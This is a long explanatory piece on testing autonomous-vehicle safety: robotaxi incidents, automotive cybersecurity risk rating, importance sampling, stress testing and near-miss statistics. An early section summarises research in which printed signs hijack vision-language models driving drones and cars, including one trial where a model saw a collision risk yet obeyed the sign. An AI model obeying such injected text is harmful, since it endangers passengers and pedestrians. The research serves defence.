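Some propose handling unusual situations by adding a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text. Such a model might correctly interpret a construction worker's handwritten sign even if its training data contained nothing like it. But software that can follow legitimate written instructions may also follow malicious ones.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", tests attacks that use signs people can read. Embodied AI is AI that controls a machine. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can place a sign in the camera's view but can't touch the vehicle or break into its computers. The attacker knows the instructions the developer gave the model and can query it, but can't see its inner workings.

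Their method has two stages. A language model proposes short phrases and learns from the target's responses which ones work. A search program then chooses the phrase and the sign's appearance together, looking for a combination that works across many pictures of a scene. They attacked two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, in three simulated or recorded tasks:

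- **Landing:** a drone has to choose the safer of two rooftops.
- **Tracking:** a drone has to find a particular police car.
- **Driving:** a car has to choose an action from camera images, for instance while pedestrians are crossing.

They also put printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked, and recorded whether the model output a command to proceed. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, it includes only pictures the attacker had not used to design the sign.

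| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL was less vulnerable to the signs but also less reliable without them. In the driving task, it gave the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time with no attack, so the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was nearly always right until the sign appeared. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better ability to read text.

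In one robot-car trial, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but treated an attacker's sign as evidence that moving was safe and directed the car to proceed. Better detection of the obstacle would not have prevented this error. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by would understand.

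A car that ignored all written text would stop the attack, but it would also ignore roadworkers' signs. Requiring proof of who wrote a sign would be impractical on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation.

These results show a weakness in two general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. None of the tests involved a commercial robotaxi, and an attacker might not know the instructions a robotaxi company gives its software. The robot car relied on one camera and had no separate system to block a dangerous command.

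### Is this risk overstated?

There are good reasons to think so. Every success described above took place in a simulation, on recorded images or under controlled test conditions. But crash records are weak evidence either way, because a police officer who finds that a car missed a stop sign has little reason to suspect that someone designed the marks on the sign to cause the failure.

Another reason is that robotaxis don't rely on cameras alone. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect a crossing truck whatever is stuck to the stop sign, and a stored map can show where permanent signs should be. But lidar cannot read a sign, a map may lack a temporary one, and Burbano and colleagues cite research in which attackers fed false points into lidar data. Still, a hidden sign would usually cause a serious crash only if the car also failed to avoid the traffic or pedestrians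 at the intersection.

When Gilmer and colleagues reviewed research on defenses, most of it assumed that an attacker would make only tiny changes to an image. They found the usual justifications for this assumption unrealistic. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag or a picture of another sign. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A defense against subtle stickers could leave the car less safe overall if it made the car worse at reading ordinary signs.

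Their argument is convincing about subtle changes, but an altered sign can go unnoticed more easily than a missing one. People report a fallen stop sign, but if an altered sign looks normal or merely dirty, human drivers will keep obeying it and nobody will replace it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and be easier to deny. The argument is also weaker against CHAI, whose signs are in plain view and cost little to print, although finding an effective one takes some skill.

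### What people have done to robotaxis

Recorded interference with robotaxis supports Gilmer and colleagues' prediction that attackers would prefer crude methods. Besides the cones and the fires in Los Angeles, a crowd destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024 (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi months after rival Cruise*). In July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy Los Angeles intersection and tore parts off it (International Business Times, *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic in Busy East Hollywood Intersection*).

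Some people exploit the car's caution while passengers are inside. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two others and threatened to kill them. The car would not drive away with a person so close, and Waymo's support staff refused to move it. The attack lasted about six minutes, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). Waymo called it a rare occurrence. In May, two men smashed the windows of another occupied Waymo in the city, and remote staff again declined to move the car. The passenger reported a possible cut from the glass, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*.

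In these attacks, the software correctly detected a person nearby and stayed still, which is normally the safe choice. A test of how well the car detects pedestrians would count this as a success. Waymo could let its cars pull away from an attacker, but they might then run over someone who was just standing close. Having no driver also has advantages. A rider surrounded by five men on e-bikes in Los Angeles told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that a human driver might have panicked and made things worse.

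A car that keeps moving can also put its passenger at risk. One woman told The Washington Post that people followed her Waymo as it drove her home (*Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted with a new form of harassment*, 2024). She didn't know how to change its route, and an emergency dispatcher said they couldn't send police to a moving vehicle.

An attack on the service as a whole can be just as simple. In July 2025, 50 people gathered on a dead-end street in San Francisco and each ordered a Waymo at the same time. Hong (2026) reports that the cars blocked the street and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. The organizer, software engineer Riley Walz, revealed the prank that October, according to Bedigan (2025). Each order was legitimate on its own, so no test of a single trip would have revealed the problem.

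These cases show that plenty of people will attack a robotaxi, which weakens one reason for dismissing adversarial inputs. Most of these people seem to want to stop the cars, damage them or frighten their passengers, and they have easy ways to do so. Safe Street Rebel told its followers to check that a car was empty before placing a cone on it. Altered signs would be more useful to someone who wanted to cause a crash without being seen. Such people are rare, which offers some protection, but a developer cannot rely on that to last. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, a company that supplies vehicle software, told Hong that AI is cutting the time and expertise needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

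### Rating attacks without a frequency

Security engineers have long had to set priorities without knowing how often attacks will happen. For road vehicles, they follow the international standard ISO/SAE 21434. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes its procedure. Engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could compromise it, and identify the attack paths, meaning the steps an attacker could take. They then rate two things:

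- **Impact:** how bad the result would be, from negligible through moderate and major to severe.
- **Feasibility:** how easily someone could carry out the attack, from very low to high.

The impact and feasibility ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. In an example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), an attack with major safety impact and high feasibility has a risk value of 4, while one with moderate impact and medium feasibility has a value of 2. If several paths lead to the same harm, engineers can use the rating of the easiest one, since an attacker will probably choose it.

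One way to rate an attack's feasibility is to add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, with more points for a harder attack. The result can depend heavily on one assumption. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) examines an attack that needs no inside knowledge of the vehicle. Removing that requirement cuts the score from 21 points to 8 and raises feasibility from low to high, with no change in impact. Engineers who assume that secrecy protects their system may therefore badly underrate the feasibility of an attack that was developed on a public program and also works on theirs.

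The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, and its example methods can give the same attack different ratings. Another of these methods considers only how remotely an attacker can act, rating network attacks highest and those needing physical contact lowest. Putting a cone on a car's hood has very low feasibility by that method, but it should rate high on the points system because it takes seconds and requires no skill.

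UN Regulation 155 makes this kind of assessment a condition of selling vehicles in many countries. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, as well as approval for each vehicle type. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) audits the company first, then assesses and tests the vehicle. According to *UN ECE R155 Executive Summary*, authorities must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not assessed every threat listed in an annex to the regulation, or has not protected the vehicle against the risks it identified. The regulation concerns cyber threats to electrical and electronic components, so it does not clearly cover a crowd surrounding a car.

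A risk value of 4 doesn't mean twice as many deaths as a value of 2, and it can't be added to a crash rate. The assessment uses feasibility instead of frequency, but feasibility measures how hard an attack is, not how many people will try it. None of the five factors in the points system covers motive or publicity, which strongly influenced the cone campaign and the fires in Los Angeles.

Analysts can still calculate how often attacks would have to succeed to change a conclusion. Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark over 271 million miles. To cancel that benefit, attacks would have to cause an extra serious crash every 5 million miles, or about three a month at the fleet's recent mileage. Waymo had only three serious crashes in its entire record, so attacks have caused them far less often than that. But the record cannot rule out a future attack that works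 on every car, which could cause more than three serious crashes in a day.

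## How can simulation find and count failures too rare to meet on the road?

Developers can use a simulator to search for inputs that make a system fail, as an attacker would, instead of waiting for failures to occur. A simulator is a program that imitates roads, traffic and sometimes the images a car's sensors would receive. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and many computers can run tests at once. But if a simulator faithfully copies ordinary traffic, crashes are as rare in it as they are on the road, so nearly every run ends without one.

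Testers make dangerous situations more common in simulation, either to find failures or to estimate how often they occur. Engineers need an example of a fault to fix it, and regulators need a failure rate to decide whether to allow a car on the road. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls the search for any failure "falsification" and treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate task.

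### Searching for a failure

A search that accepts any failure tends to return useless ones, such as an oncoming driver swerving at the last moment into a car, a crash that almost no car could avoid. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. At each step of a simulated flight, a learning program chooses the disturbances, such as the movements of the other aircraft, and the simulator calculates how ACAS X responds.

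For each disturbance, the program receives a score equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less probable disturbances score lower. A run that ends without a near collision gets a large extra penalty. The scores in a run are added together, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in failure gets the best total. Three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each, or 1 in 1,000 together, score better than a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Over many runs, the program learns which choices lead to better scores.

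Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, using a version of the method that looks for cases in which one system fails and the other doesn't. A developer of driving software could use this version after an update to look for situations that the new software handles worse. Such situations could still exist even if the search found none.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, to find failures that were more probable. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that a program rewarded for probable behavior may learn to choose only probable movements and never cause a crash. Testers often prevent this by also rewarding the program for bringing a pedestrian closer to the car.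 Koren and Kochenderfer simulated a car meeting a pedestrian who is crossing the road, and instead used an algorithm that returns to promising moments in earlier runs and explores from there. It found crashes without the extra reward.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2018) used the fact that a system fails more often before it has finished learning. They tested programs that drove a simulated car around a track or kept a simulated humanoid standing. A typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, too seldom to show what its falls had in common, but earlier versions of the same program fell much more often. The team used data from those versions to train a second program to predict which starting positions lead to a fall. They then drew many random starting positions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk,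 and repeated the process until the humanoid fell.

This works only if the finished program fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. Replaying the starting positions that caused falls in training is less reliable. For one humanoid, replaying them never produced a fall, although other starting positions still did.

### Why a found failure gives no rate

A search looks for dangerous situations, so the share of its runs that end in failure mostly reflects how good the search is. The probability of the most likely failure is also a poor guide to the total probability of failure. Suppose the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and 10,000 other crash sequences each have a probability of 1 in 100 billion. The total probability of a crash is then about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times that of the most likely sequence.

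Uesato and colleagues used their predictor both to find a failure and to estimate the failure rate, and their results show how much harder it is to estimate the rate. The table gives the number of simulated runs needed for each task. The figures for finding a failure are medians for five trained programs. The figures for estimating the rate are the runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true value with 95 percent confidence.

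| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one humanoid fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the humanoid's rate of falling | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

A predictor that recognizes only one kind of dangerous starting situation is enough to find a failure, but estimating the failure rate requires a predictor that leads the tester to every kind of failure that contributes much to that rate.

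### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results to estimate the true failure rate. It starts from the average failure rate in the previous section, Σ P(x) × fail(x), where P(x) is now the probability that ordinary traffic produces situation *x*.

The tester chooses a second distribution, q(x), in which dangerous situations are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

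**failure rate = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)**

This is the average value of [P(x) / q(x)] × fail(x) when situations come from q instead of from ordinary traffic. The tester can therefore run *n* simulations drawn from q and calculate

**estimated failure rate = (sum of P(x) / q(x) over the runs that failed) / n**

The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight of a run. If the simulator produces a situation 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, each failure in that situation counts as one thousandth of a failure. The distribution q must give a nonzero probability to every situation in which the system could fail, because otherwise the tester would never see some failures.

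To estimate a small probability *p* by plain simulation, a tester needs about 1/(p × error²) runs, where *error* is the typical error as a fraction of *p*. For a one-in-a-million event and an error of 10 percent, that is 1/(0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million runs. Suppose the tester instead draws runs from a distribution *q* that makes the event 10,000 times more likely.

| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling, ideal case |
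|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Runs needed | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Failures expected | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated rate | 100 / 100 million = 1 in a million | (100 × 1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million |

Both tests need about 100 failures for a typical error of about 10 percent, because precision depends on the number of failures, not the number of runs. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 96 deaths comes from the same arithmetic, since a 20 percent margin at 95 percent confidence corresponds to about the same typical error.

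*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) explains that the best possible q would contain only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every failure would then have the same weight, and a single run would give the exact failure rate. But nobody can construct that q without already knowing the rate, so practical methods approximate that q.

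### From a stretch of highway to whole trips

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a two-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with a test car and five other vehicles whose behavior they modeled on recordings of human drivers. They ran thousands of simulations, kept the most dangerous 1 percent, shifted q toward what those had in common, and repeated the process. The simulated drivers began to box in the test car, and those behind it drove 20 percent faster. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, which is useful but far from the ideal case.

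Two of the same researchers later helped test OpenPilot, a Level 2 highway system from Comma AI, in what they called the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The team reached the rare event in stages. If one run in ten comes fairly close to a collision, one in ten of those comes closer, and so on, then the probability of passing four stages is 1 in 10,000, but each stage is common enough to measure. They then trained a program to generate more runs like the dangerous ones they had found, and used importance sampling to correct for oversampling them.

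The researchers counted a failure whenever OpenPilot came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. This happened in about 1 in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once per 1,250 miles. They needed about a hundredth of the runs that plain simulation would have. They also found a fault that testing each component separately would have missed. When sunlight blinded the camera, the vision software correctly indicated high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car.

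The estimate of one failure per 1,250 miles applies to the simulation, not to real OpenPilot cars. At that rate, the 10 million miles OpenPilot had already driven would have included 8,000 such events, but Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. The simulation had no human driver to take over and no radar, which most OpenPilot cars use. The simulated traffic and weather may also have been harder than what OpenPilot drivers usually met.

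In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move. Because dangerous moments are rare, they removed all other moments, more than 99 percent of the total, from the training data. In simulated 400-meter drives on a two-lane highway, the network raised the crash rate from 1.58 per 10 million drives to 3.21 per 1,000. After weighting the results to correct for the added danger, their estimate of the original crash rate agreed with the result of 234 million plain simulations. To reach a 30 percent margin of error, plain simulation needed 190 million drives and the new method about 91,000.

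That is about 2,100 times fewer drives, although crashes had become about 20,000 times more likely. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 drives would have been enough. Because the weights were unequal, Feng and colleagues achieved only about a tenth of the ideal gain. The reduction was smaller for drives of 25 kilometers, the length of a typical American commute, but at about 940-fold it still made testing whole trips practical.

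### The Michigan assessment, step by step

A University of Michigan team that included several of the same researchers has published a full procedure that an outside body could use to test a car without access to its software. Liu and colleagues estimate the crash rate in five steps:

1. **Build ordinary traffic.** From recordings of human driving, they model how likely a driver is to make each maneuver, given the positions and speeds of the vehicles nearby.
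2. **Calibrate it to real crashes.** Recordings contain hardly any crashes, so they add human error. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a time. They adjust the chances of different errors until each type of crash is about as frequent as in real records.
3. **Pick the critical vehicle.** For each vehicle near the test car, they multiply the probability of each possible maneuver by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the test car. They then add up the products. The vehicle with the highest total is the critical one. If every total is zero, they leave the traffic alone.
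4. **Amplify its dangerous moves.** The critical vehicle becomes much more likely to make a dangerous maneuver, while all the others keep driving normally.
5. **Reweight the result.** The weight of a run is P/q for each choice the critical vehicle made, all multiplied together.

Suppose a human driver in a given position would cut in front of the test car one time in 10,000, and the simulator makes the driver do so one time in 10. A run in which the driver cuts in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth. If the driver stays in lane, the weight is 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. A crash that required two such cut-ins would count as one millionth of a crash.

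As a check, Liu and colleagues ran their simulation with only simulated human drivers, who had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The rates are close partly because the team had adjusted the drivers' errors to reproduce real crash frequencies. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic's density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

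### Results for Autoware

The team tested Autoware, free driving software that many researchers use. It first took a test of 14 basic skills, loosely modeled on a human driving test. For each skill, the team created between 33 and 99 cases, concentrating on difficult ones but leaving out those in which no human driver could have braked hard enough. They ran each case three times, and a single collision in any run meant failing that skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14, including following another car, stopping at red lights and letting pedestrians cross at a crosswalk. It failed these eight:

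| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across its path | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 32% |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 3% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 3% |

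The 79 percent collision rate with jaywalkers does not apply to ordinary traffic, because the team chose mostly hard cases. Autoware also passed several tests by being extremely cautious. It overreacted to vehicles cutting in front of it in 81 percent of runs, which could get it hit from behind on a real road.

To estimate the crash rate, Liu and colleagues had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with intersections and roundabouts. After weighting, the result was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This figure includes crashes at any speed, even bumps at under 5 miles per hour, so it is not a rate of severe failures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems like Waymo's.

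A system that crashes once every 330 miles is also an easy test of this method. Plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same number of crashes would take about 33 million miles, and importance sampling would matter much more. The test therefore shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but not how accurate it would be for a car safe enough to put on the road.

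The laps also exposed faults that no one was looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck, which its developers fixed after the team reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals. Such findings are useful even if the estimated crash rate is wrong, since engineers can reproduce the faults and correct them.

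### Tests with real cars

The team then tested two real cars at Mcity, the university's test track. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software, faced two of the 14 situations: a vehicle turning left across its path and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child. Using only its own sensors, the Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases. If these cases had been a random sample of such situations, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in four.

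The other car was a Lincoln with Autoware installed. It drove on an empty track and reacted to computer-simulated traffic as if the vehicles were there. It had several types of crash, as in the simulation. In one, it had a green light and braked too late for a simulated car that ran a red light. Liu and colleagues meant these laps as a demonstration and gave no crash rate. Feng and colleagues had earlier estimated a crash rate from 117 tests of a similar Lincoln on the same track. They calculated that plain testing would have taken 21 million tests.

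Driving a real car checks whether the simulator models braking and steering correctly. Driving the Lincoln did not check its perception, because the team gave the software the exact position of every vehicle, as they had in the simulation. A fault like OpenPilot's trouble with sunlight could not have appeared in the simulation or on the real car.

### When a few runs dominate the estimate

Importance sampling works badly if the tester amplifies the wrong dangers. Suppose a car crashes once per million runs. Half of its crashes involve drivers cutting in, which the simulator makes 10,000 times more likely. The other half have a cause the tester hasn't thought of, so they stay as rare as in real traffic and have a weight of about 1.

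In 10,000 runs, the tester will see about 50 cut-in crashes and almost certainly none of the others. The estimate will be one crash per two million runs, half the true rate, and it will look fairly precise because it is based on 50 crashes. About one test in 200 will include a crash of the other kind, which will count 10,000 times as much as a cut-in crash and push the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but in this example nearly every individual test gives an estimate that is too low.

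Uesato and colleagues warn of this risk. They guard against it by running a plain simulation alongside the weighted one and using the plain result if it includes at least several failures, which at most doubles the computation. This helps little with very rare failures, because the plain simulation will probably produce none. Feng and colleagues encountered the problem too, when one way of training their network led it to underestimate the crash rate. They could tell because they had also run the 234 million plain simulations, which a tester would normally want to avoid.

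The Michigan procedure could have this weakness in a less obvious form. It uses a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the test car when judging which moves are dangerous. The procedure may therefore not amplify a situation that is harmless for a human driver but confuses the software, such as a car edging slightly into a roundabout. Liu and colleagues include a setting meant to limit the effect of errors in the stand-in, but those errors are likely to be largest for software that fails in ways people don't.

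### Unbiased with respect to what?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because, on average, they equal what plain simulation of the same modeled traffic would give. The estimates can still be wrong for real roads if the traffic model is inaccurate. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true rate. Running more simulations will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct this error. Norden and colleagues accept that no search algorithm can make up for unrealistic images or unrealistic human behavior.

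Human behavior is probably the harder of the two to model accurately. These models are based on recordings of people driving among other people, which O'Kelly and colleagues point out give no insight into how people interact with automated vehicles. This matters for robotaxis because someone else ran into the Waymo in 72 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed. A simulator that misrepresents how closely people follow a robotaxi, or how they react when it stops without a clear reason, could misrepresent most of the robotaxi's crashes.

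A situation that the model leaves out has a P of zero, so no amount of amplification will produce it. Feng and colleagues modeled vehicles and road layouts but not weather. The Michigan test assumed daylight, sunny or cloudy skies and a 30-mile-per-hour limit. Neither simulation could have shown a car driving into a flooded road. A test of one car also can't show what happens when hundreds of cars request help from the same remote staff during a power cut. Developers can add each of these situations once they think of it, but they must then estimate how often it happens, and for the rarest situations they may have to guess.

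### Why an attacker has no known P

P(x) makes sense for traffic because researchers can record drivers' habits. Corso and colleagues explain that testers base such probabilities on data or expert judgment. Neither is much help with deliberate attacks, because their frequency can change within days, as it did when activists posted their video about traffic cones.

Using the probabilities of ordinary traffic instead gives attacks almost no weight in the estimate. Suppose the chance that dirt and scratches on a stop sign would form an attacker's sticker pattern is one in a trillion. A tester could put the pattern on the sign in every run and find that the car never stops. The weighting would then reduce this 100% failure rate to one in a trillion, which is correct only if nobody ever makes the sticker.

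Researchers often call these simulations adversarial, even though the critical vehicle in the Michigan test makes only the mistakes that human drivers already make, at a higher rate. Uesato and colleagues likewise restrict their search to starting conditions that could arise in normal use.

Given a threat model, a tester can still estimate how often a car fails under a particular kind of attack. Turning that into an overall failure rate requires an assumption about how often people will attack, but searching for failures does not. If testers remove the penalty on improbable disturbances from adaptive stress testing and allow everything in the threat model, the search becomes much like an attacker's. Any failure it finds is worth fixing, even if nobody can say how likely an attack is.

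## Can severe failures be predicted from milder ones or from smaller tests?

A simulator can make rare failures common, but its results depend on how well it imitates real roads. Analysts can instead use real-road data to estimate the rate of severe events from surrogate events, which are milder and more frequent, such as near misses. A fleet may have thousands of near misses for every serious crash.

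*How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines two common measures of a near miss. Time to collision is the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. A car 10 meters behind another and closing at 5 meters per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Hard braking is a cruder measure but easier to record, because detecting it requires only a car's speed.

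Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking by cars using Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. They found 18 times as many road segments with hard braking as with crashes. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, even after adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The relationship was much stronger in Virginia. If their model uses natural logarithms, ten times as much hard braking goes with about 70 percent more crashes there and only 5 percent more in California. Most of the crashes happened before the braking data was collected, so the study shows which roads are persistently dangerous but doesn't test whether hard braking predicts later crashes.

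### Do mild and severe events share causes?

Citing earlier research, Li and colleagues say that near misses can be used in place of crashes only if both have similar causes and their frequencies are strongly correlated. Similar causes are harder to establish than correlation, which is easy to check once there are enough crashes. If the causes differ, a developer could halve the number of near misses without changing the number of deaths.

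Some severe failures have different causes from the milder events that might be used to predict them. Neither hard braking nor a short time to collision would have warned of the danger when a Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, because the car slowed down before entering the water and there was no other road user to collide with. These measures would also have missed the fault that led a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian, which lay in what the software did after a collision. Even in an ordinary crash, a driver or program that never notices a pedestrian has no reason to brake.

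A measure calibrated on human drivers may also mean something different for software. If a program reacts faster than a person, it can recover from a shorter time to collision. An update that makes braking gentler will reduce hard braking whether or not it prevents crashes.

### Extending the tail to a crash

Near-miss counts alone do not give a crash rate, as the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Analysts often estimate one with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any in the data will occur. Hydrologists face the same problem when they have 50 years of river levels and need to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood.

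The usual method starts by choosing a threshold and keeping only the events beyond it. Under broad conditions, if the threshold is extreme enough, the chance that one of these events goes further than the threshold by more than *y* is approximately

**P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

The scale σ describes how far events typically go past the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out:

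- If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a distance of σ/|ξ| past the threshold, and nothing beyond that point can happen.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further step of the same size removes the same share of events.
- If ξ is positive, the tail thins more slowly, and extreme events are more common.

A crash is a near miss whose time to collision reaches zero. Suppose a camera at an intersection records 500 near misses with a time to collision below one second in 100 hours, or 43,800 a year at the same pace. Their times to collision average 0.1 seconds below the threshold. A crash is one second below it, so *y* is 1. If the shape is zero, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, which gives about two crashes a year.

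The shape makes a very large difference. Every row in this table has the same number of near misses and the same average of 0.1 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.110 | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 590,000 years |
| −0.05 | 0.105 | 1 in 414,000 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 1 in 22,000 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 1 in 4,700 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 1 in 1,800 | 25 |

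With 500 near misses, an estimate of the shape has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.09, so the data could rule out almost nothing in the table. Recording 50,000 near misses would narrow the predicted rate to between about 1.4 and 2.8 crashes a year, if the formula holds exactly. Recording that many at this intersection would take 14 months, long enough to see a crash or two directly.

The choice of threshold adds to the uncertainty. Too mild a threshold lets in ordinary traffic, which the formula doesn't describe, and too strict a threshold leaves too few events to estimate the shape. Analysts often choose the threshold by finding where the estimates level off on a graph, and two analysts may pick different points. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), which applies the same formula to language models, proposes checking that the result survives a change of threshold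 before anyone relies on it.

### Predictions compared with real crashes

Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, predicted the yearly number of rear-end crashes at three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. They used post-encroachment times measured from three or four hours of video at each intersection, and compared the predictions with crash records for 2013 to 2015. Two of the videos were from 2012, before the crashes, and the third was from June 2015.

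Their own method estimates the threshold together with the rest of the model, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. They compared this method with choosing the threshold from graphs and with quantile regression, which sets the threshold so that a fixed share of near misses lies beyond it.

| Intersection | Recorded crashes per year | Their best model (95% interval) | Threshold from graphs | Quantile regression |
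|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 Ave and 128 St | 4.7 | 5.3 (0 to 52) | 24 | 44 |
| 72 Ave and 132 St | 0.3 | 0.0 (0 to 2.1) | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| Fraser Hwy and 168 St | 3.3 | 3.5 (0 to 38) | 357 | 199 |

The best model's central estimates are close, considering that they come from a few hours of video. But at Fraser Highway, changing how the threshold was set moved the prediction from 3.5 crashes a year to 357. Yue and colleagues also tried four other versions of their model, which predicted 3.7, 56, 111 and 131 crashes there. The best version also fit the near misses best, so an analyst could have picked it without seeing the crash records. Still, its interval of 0 to 38 crashes a year is too wide to show whether the intersection is safe, whereas three years of crash records give an interval of 1.6 to 6.1.

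Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) predicted crash rates from simulated near misses in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated five hours of traffic at each of five intersections in Leeds, England, using a driving model trained on recordings of human drivers. When they fitted the tail to each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95 percent intervals around the crash rates for 2021 to 2023. When they fitted all five hours together, only three did. At an intersection with one recorded crash a year, the hourly fits predicted 1.79 a year and the combined fit predicted 0.01. At another, where the police had recorded two crashes in three years, the combined fit gave a tail that ended 0.2 seconds short of a collision, which implied that crashes were impossible.

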